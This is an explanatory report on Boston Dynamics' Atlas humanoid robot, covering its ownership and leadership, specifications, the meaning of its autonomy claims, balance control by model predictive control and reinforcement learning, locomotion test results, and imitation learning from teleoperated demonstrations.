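# Boston Dynamics' autonomous humanoid robots and the obstacles to general-purpose robot autonomy

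## Atlas, its makers' goal, and what counts as autonomy

Boston Dynamics, an American company, makes the humanoid robot Atlas and intends it for physical work, first in car factories and eventually in homes. A humanoid has roughly human proportions, two arms and usually two legs. The main argument for that shape is that buildings, shelves, stairs and tools already fit human bodies, so a robot of the same build could in principle work in an existing factory as it is. Boston Dynamics also wants Atlas to be general-purpose, able to do many different tasks without re-engineering for each. Factories have used robots for decades, but most do one job in one spot, and an engineer has to reprogram them when the job changes.

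### The company and its robots

Boston Dynamics began in 1992 as an offshoot of the Leg Lab, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology group that studied walking and running machines. It has had three owners since, according to *波士顿动力任命AI老将罗希特·普拉萨德为新任CEO，加速Physical AI商业化* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Google bought the company in 2013. Google's parent, Alphabet, announced a sale to the Japanese investment group SoftBank in 2017. In 2021, the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor Group completed its purchase of an 80 percent stake in a deal that valued the company at about $1.1 billion.

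By late 2026 Hyundai was close to owning all of Boston Dynamics. In July SoftBank exercised a put option, a contractual right to make Hyundai's side buy its remaining shares. *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Nam, 2026) reports that those shares came to 9.65 percent of the company, at an estimated price of 500 billion won. Despite that headline, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) stated only that its shareholders were "pursuing" the acquisition, subject to approvals. It is unclear whether the purchase has closed, as there seems to be no public confirmation. "Hyundai" also refers to several owners. Under the plan described in *정의선, 보스턴다이나믹스 인수과정서 개인 지분 확대할 듯* (설, 2026), an investment firm that belongs to Hyundai Motor, Kia and the parts maker Hyundai Mobis would end up with 62.5 percent, the logistics affiliate Hyundai Glovis with 12.5 percent, and the group's executive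 chair, Chung Euisun, with 25 percent personally.

Two of the company's robots already do paid work. The four-legged Spot walks around industrial sites, collecting data and checking for hazards. Stretch unloads boxes in warehouses and, by the company's count, has unloaded more than 20 million since its launch in 2023, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). In an interview for Hyundai Motor Group's *[HMG Tech Talent Forum 2026 Series ③] Zachary Jackowski* (2026), Jackowski, who led the design of every generation of Spot and is now chief product and technology officer, said he was proudest that customers use Spot for real work and like it enough to expand their fleets to "many tens of Spots". By that measure, commercial success for the company has so far meant robots that do a narrow job reliably, with dozens per customer.

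Atlas is older than either product. The first version, from 2013, moved its joints with pressurised oil. According to CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot*, in 2021 it could run, jump and keep its balance after a push, but it was bulky and moved stiffly. Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic machine in 2024 and replaced it with an electric one, which can turn its arms, head and torso through a full circle and get up off the floor using only its feet.

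The electric Atlas exists as a research prototype, 1.75 metres tall, and a larger product version, which Boston Dynamics unveiled in January 2026 at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. The best-known early appearances, a factory test in October 2025 and the stage show at CES, both featured the prototype, though news coverage often does not distinguish between the two.

### What the product Atlas can physically do

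The figures below come from the launch announcement by Boston Dynamics (2026), investor slides that Hyundai Mobis (2026) presented in May, and The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. They are specifications for a new product, and its performance over long service may differ.

| Property | Product Atlas |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1.9 m, 90 kg |
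| Reach | 2.3 m |
| Degrees of freedom | 56 |
| Heaviest lift | 50 kg |
| Repeated lifting | 30 kg |
| Battery life | About four hours |
| Battery change | Under three minutes, by the robot itself |
| Replacing a limb | Under five minutes |
| Sensing | Cameras covering 360 degrees, touch sensors |
| Protection | IP67 (dust-tight, survives brief immersion in water) |
| Working temperature | −20 to 40 °C |

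A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move, such as bending one joint. Six are enough to bring a tool to any position and angle within reach (three for position, three for orientation), which is why many industrial arms have exactly six. Atlas has 56, so it can reach the same object in many different postures. This makes it more flexible in cramped spaces, but its software must also compute far more at every instant.

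Atlas can lift up to 50 kilograms, but only 30 kilograms repeatedly, and a factory job consists mostly of repeated lifting.

### Who is in control

Boston Dynamics lists three ways of controlling Atlas: an autonomous mode, teleoperation, and steering from a tablet.

In autonomous mode, a policy chooses the robot's actions. A policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. It can be written as *a* = π(*o*), where *o* is everything the robot senses at a given moment and *a* is the set of commands sent to its joints. The inputs in *o* come from cameras, touch sensors and proprioception, which is the robot's sensing of its own joint positions, speeds and forces.

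In teleoperation, a person steers the robot's movements directly, often with a virtual-reality headset. The tablet presumably gives coarser control, closer to directing where the robot walks than to moving its fingers. Even a teleoperated humanoid balances automatically, because no operator could command dozens of joints quickly enough to keep it upright. The person decides what the robot should do and perhaps how its hands should move, and software computes movements that do this while keeping the robot balanced. So when a company calls a humanoid autonomous, the interesting claim is that the robot makes the decisions about the task, since balance is automatic even under teleoperation.

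Onlookers cannot easily tell whether Atlas is acting autonomously or under remote control. On the CES stage, it got up from the floor, walked about for several minutes, waved to the audience and swivelled its head while an engineer piloted it remotely from nearby (WBUR, 2026). Three months earlier, at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia, a research Atlas had sorted roof racks for the assembly line on its own. In July 2026, Hyundai Motor Group cited two further feats as signs of progress, delivering the match ball at a World Cup game and carrying a 23-kilogram refrigerator, but did not state whether a person or the robot's software made the decisions in either. Both feats are evidence of strength and coordination, but without that detail they are not evidence of autonomy.

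Teleoperation is also used to teach Atlas. Employees guide the robot through a task with a headset, or perform the task themselves in a motion-capture suit, and the recordings become training material, according to The Decoder. Training a policy to reproduce recorded human demonstrations is called imitation learning. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error against a score for success. For Atlas, thousands of simulated copies of the robot practise at once. Scott Kuindersma, the company's head of robotics research, described the change in approach to *60 Minutes* as "more about teaching, and demonstrations, and machine learning than manual programming", The American Bazaar reports.

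### The goal, in the companies' words

Boston Dynamics has fairly consistently wanted its robots to have broad abilities. *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, its October 2024 announcement of a project with the Toyota Research Institute, quotes Robert Playter, then the chief executive, on "general-purpose humanoids" and "useful robots that solve real-world problems". A few months later, the company announced a second partnership, with the Robotics & AI Institute, to build "dynamic and generalizable capabilities" on Atlas through reinforcement learning (Boston Dynamics, 2025).

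The January 2026 launch announcement goes further and is the closest thing to an official statement of the goal. In it, Boston Dynamics describes a robot that performs a wide array of industrial tasks, learns new ones quickly, adapts to changing surroundings and works "autonomously with minimal supervision". Playter called it a first step towards a long-term goal, "useful robots that can walk into our homes", for which the company gave no date.

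That announcement uses the phrase "minimal supervision", not "fully autonomous". Minimal supervision still involves a person, and the phrase does not specify how much of that person's time the robot may take. One attendant for twenty robots would qualify, and arguably so would one for three. "Fully autonomous", taken literally, means working whole shifts with no person watching, steering or standing by to rescue the robot. Engineers call any moment when a person must reset, correct or take over the robot an intervention. If interventions are allowed, a stuck robot only needs to detect that it is stuck and ask for help. A fully autonomous robot must also get itself out, whatever the cause, and that ability is much harder to build because the causes vary so much.

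Hyundai Motor Group made a stronger claim in its own announcement at the same show, that Atlas "operates independently from day one". But its examples were automatic battery replacement and continuous operation. Boston Dynamics also gives the most detail about the battery routine, in which the robot walks to a charging station, changes its batteries and returns to work. This autonomy is real and valuable, but it is a fixed routine at a purpose-built station, so it is little evidence of how the robot copes with a part it has never seen. Hyundai also writes in the announcement that people "maintain full control", that human workers will train and oversee the robots, and that most tasks take up to a day to teach.

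These statements are consistent if "independently" means that Atlas should carry out a task by itself once people have taught it, with other people nearby to monitor and help. That is a demanding goal for a factory, but well short of a robot that needs no supervision. In the standard company description at the end of the launch announcement, Boston Dynamics still described Atlas as a platform "currently in development".

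### A new chief executive

Playter left before the product entered service. *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down* (Wessling, 2026) reported that he would leave on 27 February 2026 and planned to retire. He had joined the company in 1994 and led it since 2019. The chief financial officer, Amanda McMaster, took over in the interim. *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics* (Jones, 2026) reported that other senior people left around the same time, including the chief operating officer, the chief strategy officer and the chief technology officer, Aaron Saunders, who went to Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory and partner on Atlas.

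On 7 October Rohit Prasad became chief executive of Boston Dynamics. Prasad had spent nearly 14 years researching machine learning at Raytheon BBN Technologies, then 12 years at Amazon, bringing the voice assistant Alexa from its early stages to a mass product and later leading the Nova family of AI models, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026). Boston Dynamics said Prasad would bring experience in turning "physical AI" breakthroughs into commercial success, according to KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*. Physical AI is the industry's current name for systems that perceive, understand and act in the real world.

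Commentators have emphasized different halves of that stated purpose. 虎嗅网 treats the appointment mainly as a commercial one, arguing that Boston Dynamics, which is famous for what its robots can do but still loses money, now has to show that those abilities can support a business at scale. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*, points out that Prasad's background is primarily in AI, not robotics, though Alexa did involve software inside a physical product. One appointment is weak evidence about strategy, but if the company regarded walking and balance as its main remaining problem, it would probably have looked for a different kind of leader.

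### Three scales of autonomy

The car industry grades self-driving on a single scale from level 0 to level 5. This works tolerably because driving is one task. A single scale is too crude for a general-purpose robot, which may need no help with one job in one place and be useless at everything else. In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed a better model for unmanned vehicles, called ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems). It separately rates how independent a machine is of people, how complex its mission is and how difficult its environment is. Adapted to robots that handle objects, the model gives three scales.

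- **Who decides the movements.** At the bottom a person teleoperates the robot. In the middle a policy or program acts while a person supervises and intervenes. At the top the robot works unsupervised.
- **How varied the tasks are.** The range runs from one repeated motion, through a family of related jobs, to whatever someone happens to ask for.
- **How unstructured the place is.** At one end is a fenced cell where every object sits in a fixed position. At the other is an unstructured setting, whose objects, layout and people nobody has arranged for the robot and which change without notice.

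Four cases show how far apart the scales can pull. The placements are approximate.

| Case | Who decides | Variety of tasks | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm behind a fence | A fixed program, with nobody steering | One | Fully arranged for the robot |
| Spot on an inspection route | Software, with a person to call on | A few kinds of measurement | A working site, mapped beforehand |
| Atlas sorting car parts | A policy, under supervision | One family of jobs | A factory area with familiar parts and racks |
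| Robot tidying a stranger's kitchen | A policy, ideally unsupervised | Dozens, many unforeseen | Unstructured |

The welding arm scores very high on the first scale and as low as possible on the others. It can run shift after shift with nobody at the controls because engineers removed every surprise in advance. The fence is part of this, since it keeps people out so that the arm never has to allow for them.

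Spot works in less orderly places. People walk through the sites it inspects, doors close and pallets move, so the robot must adjust its steps and path as it goes. But it mostly records images and sound, so an error usually results in a missed reading, and the site is largely the same the next day.

Atlas has to pick up parts, and with a bad grasp it can drop a part, damage it or put the wrong one on the line. In *Atlas sorts car parts*, Weindl reports that the robot performed its task autonomously under real working conditions for the first time in the Georgia test. But this was a test with a television crew present, and The American Bazaar writes that the robot "practiced" the sorting. It seems fair to classify this as supervised autonomy on one task, in a building that its owner controls.

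A kitchen is near the far end of all three scales at once, and the difficulties multiply. If a household robot must know 50 chores and each can arise in 1,000 meaningfully different kitchens, there are 50,000 combinations, not counting changes within a kitchen, such as a toy left on the floor. Engineers cannot write a program for each combination, so a policy trained in some kitchens has to work in new ones.

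A company can move a robot far along the scales of task and place by moving it back down the first scale and putting a skilled teleoperator in charge. Some of the more impressive robot videos rely on this. The same hardware can then attempt work in an unfamiliar kitchen today, because a person supplies the judgement. The result shows that the robot's body is capable of the work, but not whether any existing policy is.

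Hyundai, by contrast, plans to validate Atlas one process at a time, beginning with parts sequencing (setting out components in the order the assembly line will need them) and moving to assembly later. The robot's surroundings stay nearly constant while its range of tasks grows slowly. The factory can also move a rack or change a container where Atlas struggles, which a robot's maker cannot do in other people's kitchens.

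## How a humanoid keeps its balance and moves

Atlas has to stay upright whatever its hands are doing, and software controls its balance even when a person steers the arms. Boston Dynamics has relied on two methods for this. Model predictive control recalculates the robot's movements many times a second, using a mathematical model of its body. Reinforcement learning does most of the computation beforehand, training a policy in simulation that then runs on the robot.

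### Why a two-legged robot is always close to falling

A table stays upright because its weight lies well inside the area between its legs. A humanoid's weight is high above the ground, and its area of support is much smaller, just a single foot for much of each stride. Once its centre of mass (the average position of its weight) moves beyond that area, gravity tips the robot over, and it falls faster the further it leans.

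Engineers usually describe this with the linear inverted pendulum, which reduces the robot to one mass that stays at a constant height *z* on weightless legs. Let *x* be the horizontal position of the mass and *p* the centre of pressure, the point under the foot where the ground's push effectively acts. The push must hold up the robot's weight, *mg*, and it points from *p* towards the mass, so its horizontal part is *mg*(*x* − *p*)/*z*. Dividing by *m* gives the horizontal acceleration:

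*x*″ = (*g*/*z*)(*x* − *p*)

Because the acceleration points away from *p*, rather than back towards a resting point as in a hanging pendulum, errors grow roughly as e^(ω*t*), where ω = √(*g*/*z*). For a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, ω is about 3.3 per second, so an uncorrected error doubles about every 0.2 seconds.

The robot can move *p* by pressing with its toes or heel, but only within the length of its foot. How far *p* must move to bring the robot to rest depends on the speed *v* of the mass as well as its position. The answer is the capture point:

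capture point = *x* + *v*/ω

If the robot puts its centre of pressure at the capture point and keeps it there, its centre of mass comes to rest directly above. For example, a push might move a standing robot's centre of mass forward at 0.5 metres per second. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres high, the capture point is 0.5/3.3 metres, or about 15 centimetres, ahead of it, where 3.3 is the square root of gravitational acceleration divided by height. A robot whose toes reach 18 centimetres forward can recover by pressing on them, but one whose toes reach only 12 centimetres has to step.

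Delay makes the step longer, because the gap between the capture point and the centre of pressure also grows as e^(ω*t*). Even if the robot with the shorter reach presses on its toes at once, the gap grows from 3 centimetres to more than 8 in 0.3 seconds, so the robot must step about 20 centimetres ahead instead of 15. Slow sensing or computing can therefore make a robot fall even if its legs are strong enough.

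The same equation shows why slippery floors are hard. Friction can supply a horizontal push of at most μ times the robot's weight, where μ is the coefficient of friction, so the foot will slip if it lands more than a horizontal distance of μ*z* from the mass. If μ is 0.2, as it might be on an oily floor, that limit is 18 centimetres. The robot could still recover from the push that set it moving at 0.5 metres per second, but at 0.7 metres per second it would need a 21-centimetre step, and the foot would slide.

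This simple model leaves out the arms, the turning of the trunk and changes in height, all of which give a real robot more ways to keep its balance. Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* includes a simulation in which a basketball hits Atlas at 20 metres per second while the robot stands on one foot. Atlas falls without a long pole but stays up when holding one, because it uses the pole's inertia as a tightrope walker does.

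### Model predictive control

Model predictive control chooses movements by repeatedly simulating a short stretch of the future and optimising over it. Each cycle runs as follows.

1. **Estimate the state.** Software combines readings from joint, force and inertial sensors into an estimate of the robot's posture, its speed and which feet are on the ground.
2. **Predict.** A model computes how that state would develop over the next moments under a candidate series of actions.
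3. **Optimise.** The controller searches for the series with the lowest cost, which typically adds up departures from the desired motion and the effort involved. It considers only series that are physically possible. Feet can push on the ground but not pull, friction has a limit, and joints and motors have limited range and strength.
4. **Act.** The robot carries out only the first action in the series.
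5. **Repeat.** The controller measures the state again and makes a new plan.

The controller minimises Σ ℓ(*s*ₖ, *u*ₖ) over a short horizon, subject to *s*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₖ, *u*ₖ) and the physical limits. Here *s* is the state, *u* the action, ℓ the cost and *f* the model. The controller discards most of each plan and replans, which lets the robot correct itself. If a foot slips, the next plan starts from where the foot actually is.

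The method depends on having a good model *f* in advance. A simple model misses details, and a complex one may take too long to compute. Boston Dynamics acknowledges that an inaccurate model usually makes Atlas fall. Engineers used a very simple model, with only the robot's total centre of mass and inertia, for the parkour and dance videos of the older hydraulic Atlas. To make it carry and throw things, they added the motion of every joint, the momentum of every link and the forces between robot and object. Atlas could then shift its weight back before picking up something heavy, and it jogged over boxes while holding a 15.9-kilogram bar. But the engineers had to give the controller an explicit model of the object, and a factory or a home contains many objects that nobody has modelled.

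For the parkour routines, engineers also had to supply a rough map of the obstacles, the stunt to perform at each, and a library of template movements computed beforehand, according to Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas*. A depth camera located the actual obstacles, and the controller adjusted the templates to fit. Atlas could adapt this way only within a range that its engineers had prepared. A template for jumping off a 40-centimetre platform also worked for one of 52 centimetres. If someone moved a box half a metre to the side, Atlas found it and jumped there, but if the box was too far away, it stopped.

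### Reinforcement learning in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a computer does the searching during training, before the robot runs the policy. It adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ], where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The trained policy typically outputs a target angle for each joint about 50 times a second, and a simpler controller, which acts like a spring with a damper, turns those targets into motor torques.

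Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe such a reward in unusual detail in *ReLoco*. They trained a single policy to make Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5-kilogram humanoid, walk, run and get up after falling. One term in the reward is exp(−4*e*²), where *e* is the difference between the commanded and actual speed in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1, and an error of half a metre per second earns 0.37. Other terms subtract points for stumbling, sliding feet, large torques and abrupt changes of command.

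A policy rewarded only for performing the task followed speed commands more accurately than any other version, but it failed all 1,250 simulated attempts to stand up. Three versions that were also rewarded for resembling human movements succeeded in 90 to 97 percent of attempts. To help the policy learn to stand, Fu and colleagues applied an upward force of 400 newtons to the simulated robot's head and gradually removed it as the success rate improved. Training took about two billion time steps of 0.02 seconds each, equivalent to about 15 months of continuous practice.

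Recorded human movements must be adapted to a robot's body. In *Can Football Teach a Robot to Move*, Boston Dynamics engineers Shu and Abe describe teaching Atlas an elaborate kick. They recorded a person with motion capture, mapped the movement onto Atlas's differently arranged joints, and used reinforcement learning to find motor commands that would reproduce it without a fall. Atlas got a year's worth of simulated practice in 24 hours. Mapping is a common source of errors, since a movement that suits a person may put a robot's leg through the floor. Fu and colleagues measured an average ground-penetration rate of 29 percent in their mapped movements. They then had a simulated robot perform the movements under realistic physics and used those performances as the reference instead, which reduced the rate to below 1 percent.

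No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers vary the simulated physics during training, a technique called domain randomisation. Fu and colleagues changed the mass of the robot's base by up to 3 kilograms and the mass of its limbs by up to 20 percent, moved its centre of mass by up to 3 centimetres, and applied sudden changes in velocity large enough to knock it over. A policy that works on thousands of slightly different simulated robots is more likely to work on the real one.

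Boston Dynamics used this approach to have Atlas lift a small refrigerator. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi describe the training in *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*. They started from a simple animation, rewarded Atlas for staying close to it while keeping hold of the load, and pushed and pulled on both robot and refrigerator during millions of hours of simulated practice. The training loads weighed 23 to 32 kilograms, but the real Atlas carried more than 45 kilograms, with loose items shifting inside the refrigerator. It adjusted to the load mainly through proprioception, understandably, since a camera cannot show how much a closed refrigerator weighs. A learned policy produced the movement, though people had chosen the manoeuvre and animated it.

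Sim-to-real transfer means training in simulation and then running the result on the physical robot. Boston Dynamics (2025) called it one of the hardest parts of applying reinforcement learning to robots. Its engineers now describe the gap between simulation and reality as very small for the product Atlas. Rodriguez and colleagues credit the hardware, which uses only two types of actuator (the motor units that drive the joints) and so is easier to simulate accurately. Shu and Abe write that almost all of Atlas's learned skills worked on the robot at the first attempt. Neither account includes counts of successes and failures.

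*RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Amazon and several universities, gives counts of successful runs for a different robot, the small Unitree G1. The policy completed 10 of 10 simulated runs in each direction over a course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones, and 6 of 10 runs on a similar physical course. Three other versions of the policy had about the same error in training but completed between zero and two of ten runs in simulation, so training error was a poor guide to how well the robot would walk.

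Reinforcement learning still depends on a model, the simulator, and still requires preparation for each job. Shu and Abe expect Atlas to need new training every time it enters a new environment.

### The Robotics & AI Institute and the wheeled Atlas

Much of this work on Atlas goes back to the February 2025 partnership between Boston Dynamics and the Robotics & AI Institute, which Boston Dynamics founder Marc Raibert leads. The two organisations had already used reinforcement learning to make Spot run at a record 5.2 metres per second. For Atlas, they agreed to build a shared training system with three aims, according to Boston Dynamics: transferring agile movements from simulation to the robot, combining walking with handling things such as doors and levers, and using the whole body for tasks such as moving heavy objects.

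About a month later the company released a video of Atlas walking, running and crawling using learned policies. Popular Science's *Humanoid robots are breakdancing, with mixed results* found that Atlas walked and ran easily enough, but that its crawling was stiff and its rolling needed work. The refrigerator lift, about a year later, is a good example of the whole-body contact the partners had set out to study.

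On 9 November 2026, Boston Dynamics released a video of an Atlas with wheels in place of feet. Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026), quoting a trade publication, reports that the conversion needed one new part, an adapter that mounts an ordinary scooter rim on each ankle. In simulation, the controls engineer Andy Wu replaced each foot with a wheel and treated it as an ankle that can rotate continuously. The controller used classical motor control for basic stability and reinforcement learning for quick reactions.

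Wheels make balancing harder because a wheel touches the ground at nearly a single point. The robot cannot shift its centre of pressure from heel to toe, so it has to drive the wheel underneath its weight instead. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) describes the experiment mainly as a test of whether the motors can sustain high torque and speed while the robot accelerates, turns and brakes. Atlas dashed sideways, balanced on one wheel and landed a full spinning jump on its first attempt. Wu was surprised that Atlas had learned in training to roll on its wheels during the sideways dash.

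That is good evidence for the motors and for how easily the training method adapts to a changed body, but not for endurance or object handling. Neither report gives a failure rate. Wu named the response to a failed actuator as the next question to study, which matters a great deal because the robot cannot stay standing when switched off. The report that Slashdot quotes also concludes that the combined controller outperforms either method alone, but it gives no figures for each separately. Boston Dynamics has no plans to sell the wheeled version.

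### What has changed since the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The best-known public test of humanoids took place in June 2015 in Pomona, California. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted robots that could help after disasters. Several competing teams used the hydraulic Atlas. Each robot had one hour to score eight points for tasks that included driving a car, opening a door, pulling a lever and climbing stairs, and the top prize was $2 million, according to WGBH's *At DARPA Challenge Robots Slowly Move Toward Better Disaster Recovery* (2015).

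A DARPA representative had predicted that most or all of the robots at the DARPA Robotics Challenge would fall at some point, and many did. WGBH counted 23 robots in the competition, while Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* counted 24 and reported that only a few got through the course on their feet. On the first day, people used a gantry to lift fallen robots upright, which the rules allowed. The exception was Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP, which got up by itself, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall*.

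Operators controlled some of these robots much more than others. The second-placed team let its robot work alone until it got stuck or trouble seemed likely, and then a person took over. According to The Robot Report, the fourth-placed team had nine people controlling its robot, Momaro, across the tasks. Several of the best finishers avoided the problem of balancing on two feet: CHIMP rolled on tracks, Momaro had wheels on its four legs, and the winning robot, DRC-Hubo, could kneel and drive on wheels.

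Even so, the finals improved on the December 2013 trials, when tethers caught falling robots and operators did even more of the work, according to Robohub's *Don't Be Fooled by Robots Falling Down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

The 2015 Atlas was too top-heavy, and its arms too weak, to get up reliably, according to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Robots in the challenge also failed to steady themselves on nearby supports, because their programmers avoided extra contacts. Holding a rail makes stairs mechanically easier, but every additional contact complicates the computation. The next Atlas soon walked on snow and stood up after a fall, and it had also done a backflip by the time IEEE Spectrum published *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Shows Off Parkour Skills*. Reinforcement learning has since made contact much less of an obstacle, and the electric Atlas can press a refrigerator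 against its own body.

Progress is harder to measure for whole missions. In 2015 a robot had to drive, open a door, use tools and climb stairs in one run, but most recent locomotion trials test only walking.

### Is locomotion solved?

Researchers now know how to make a humanoid walk over rough ground, climb stairs and get up after a fall, which few robots could do in 2015. However, most published trials are short and use light loads and purpose-built obstacles, so they do not show that locomotion is solved.

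The highest success rates come from tests of one obstacle at a time. In *STEP* (2026), a Noetix E1 humanoid with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, completed 98 of 100 trials on indoor obstacles without human help. In a separate set of simulations, the camera's last image stayed frozen for the whole run. The simulated obstacles differed in size from the physical ones.

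| Terrain | Physical trials completed | Simulated success with a frozen depth image |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 20 of 20 | 100% up, 84.5% down |
| High platform | 20 of 20 | 89.1% |
| Gap | 18 of 20 | 0% |
| Stepping stones | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Stairs are regular and continuous, so a robot can feel its way along them. The physical robot climbed and descended stairs backwards in all 20 trials without seeing where it was going. A robot cannot feel its way across a gap or stepping stones like this. Timing also matters, as the pendulum equation would suggest. Delaying the camera data by only 20 milliseconds cut success on simulated stepping stones to zero for a version of the policy that had not been trained to predict what it would sense. With the same delay, the full version succeeded in 88.6 percent of runs.

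Other groups report similar results on single obstacles. The robot in *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) climbed stairs in 10 of 10 trials, although it had to stop and stand before switching between its policies for stairs, platforms and running. The robot in *DAMP* (2026) completed the 100-metre obstacle course at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games. Small samples leave reliability uncertain, and a robot that succeeds in 20 of 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of about one in seven.

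The risk of failure also adds up along a route. A robot that clears each obstacle 98 percent of the time will clear 25 in a row only about 60 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues measured the same success rate on their physical course, where a single misstep ended the run. A successful run covered about 200 metres in two minutes. Two of the four failures happened on the stepping stones, which were 25 centimetres wide for a 21-centimetre foot. Another happened at the side edge of a staircase, and the other happened when a 2-kilogram load swung on its hook and pulled the robot off balance.

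That last failure qualifies the impression given by the refrigerator video. The difficulty of carrying a load depends on how it moves as well as how much it weighs. A heavy object held firmly against the body moves with the robot, while even a light one that swings keeps shifting the combined centre of mass. Training matters too. In simulation, a version of the policy that had never been trained with forces on its hands completed only 3 of 10 runs with a 2.5-kilogram load. For the refrigerator, Rodriguez and colleagues write that Atlas became very consistent but do not report how often it failed.

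Recovery from falls has improved most clearly. Fu and colleagues kicked the standing Tiangong robot 47 times. It stayed on its feet five times and fell 34 times with the policy still running, and it got up after every one of those falls, in under three seconds on average. In the other eight attempts, the hardware's protection triggered immediately. The robot therefore carried on by itself after 39 of the 47 kicks, or 83 percent. It also carried on in 20 of 21 attempts when kicked while walking or running. The researchers did not measure the force of the kicks. The policy has no camera input, so the robot cannot detect a stair or a hole before stepping on it. Its outdoor walking without assistance or falls totaled about ten minutes, roughly one-fiftieth of a factory shift.

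There is less evidence about slips. Fu and colleagues tested on paving, brick and grassy slopes, and the *STEP* and *RPL* courses consisted of stairs, slopes, platforms, gaps and stones. None of the three papers describes a physical trial on an oily or icy floor, although oil spills are common in car plants. A fall there could also injure someone, so getting up quickly afterwards only partly solves the problem.

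### Why acrobatics say little about useful work

A backflip demands much more of a humanoid's motors than walking across a factory with a box, but it can be easier to program. Engineers choose the movement in advance, train or optimise the software for exactly that movement, and have the robot perform it on a floor they know. If it fails, they can film it again. A robot carrying parts has to start from whatever position it is in, cope with a load that may shift and people crossing its path, and succeed every time.

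Boston Dynamics still has a reasonable case for the stunts. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a 90-kilogram robot can do handstands and backflips only if it manages the heat of its motors very well, which will also help it work in hot places. They add that the robot learns balance, the use of its full range of motion and recovery from slips by practicing such moves. The heat argument is convincing as far as the hardware goes, but a stunt video cannot show whether the skills transfer to other tasks. The company could test this by training one policy with the acrobatics and another without, then counting how often each falls while carrying parts across a factory.

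## How Atlas learns a task from human demonstrations

Boston Dynamics also trains Atlas by imitation learning, because showing the robot what to do is often much easier than setting up a task for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can simulate the task accurately and score the result automatically, and many handling jobs don't meet both conditions. Cloth and rope bend in ways that are hard to simulate, and it is hard to write a formula that rewards a neatly sorted shelf.

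The best-documented case is a large behavior model, a single policy that learns from demonstrations of many tasks and takes an instruction in words to select one. In October 2024, Boston Dynamics agreed to develop such models for Atlas with Toyota Research Institute, Toyota's research arm. Boston Dynamics' Scott Kuindersma and the institute's Russ Tedrake were to lead the work. Boston Dynamics contributed the robot and a way to teleoperate it, and the institute contributed its experience with large behavior models.

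In August 2025 the partners released a video of a single large behavior model controlling Atlas, and Boston Dynamics explained how it had trained the model. One of the skills was taking a Spot robot's leg from a cart, folding it and putting it on a shelf.

### Recording and selecting demonstrations

To record a demonstration, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and sees a stereo view from the cameras in Atlas's head. When the operator moves a hand one centimetre, the robot's hand also moves one centimetre. In the first version of the system, Atlas had to stand still. Engineers then added trackers to the operator's feet, so that Atlas steps or widens its stance when the operator does. For example, Boston Dynamics says Atlas can reach into a box on the floor only with its knees bent and feet far apart.

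The operator commands where the robot's hands, torso and feet should go, and the model predictive controller turns those commands into joint movements. Each recording pairs the robot's sensor data with the operator's commands. Once trained, the policy takes the operator's place, sending the same kind of command to the same controller.

Boston Dynamics wanted operators to work with the same information as the policy. If an operator could walk around a shelf and look behind it, the recordings would include movements that depend on things outside the policy's camera images. However, operators also get tactile feedback, while the policy receives only camera images, proprioception and the instruction.

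Operators recorded demonstrations on Atlas, in simulation, and on a test stand consisting of only Atlas's upper body. The stand has the same arms, grippers and software as the full robot, so demonstrations recorded on it can help train both.

Staff then review the recordings, discard poor ones and label the rest. Boston Dynamics does not give its criteria, but Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues' *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the institute's large study of such models, gives examples of this work. For some training data, the researchers removed the pause before the operator began by cutting the start of each recording until a gripper had moved 5 centimetres or turned 15 degrees. Each of the institute's recordings had one instruction written by a person and five rewordings by ChatGPT, so that the policy would not depend on exact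 wording.

Boston Dynamics trains one network on recordings of all the tasks, including those from the institute's table-mounted arms. It then tests the network on a set of tasks, in simulation and on the robot, and uses the results to decide what to record next. For example, if Atlas kept dropping the leg while folding it, operators could record more demonstrations of folding.

### What goes into the policy and what comes out

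The policy receives images 30 times a second, along with proprioception and the written instruction, and uses a short history of sensor data. For each thirtieth of a second, it outputs the joint positions of both grippers, the sideways turn of the neck, and a pose for the torso, each hand and each foot.

A single action consists of at least 45 numbers. At least 30 describe five poses, because each pose is a position and an orientation, which together take at least six numbers. Another 14 are for the two grippers, which have seven joints each, and one is for the neck. The controller calculates the elbow and knee angles, so the action doesn't include them.

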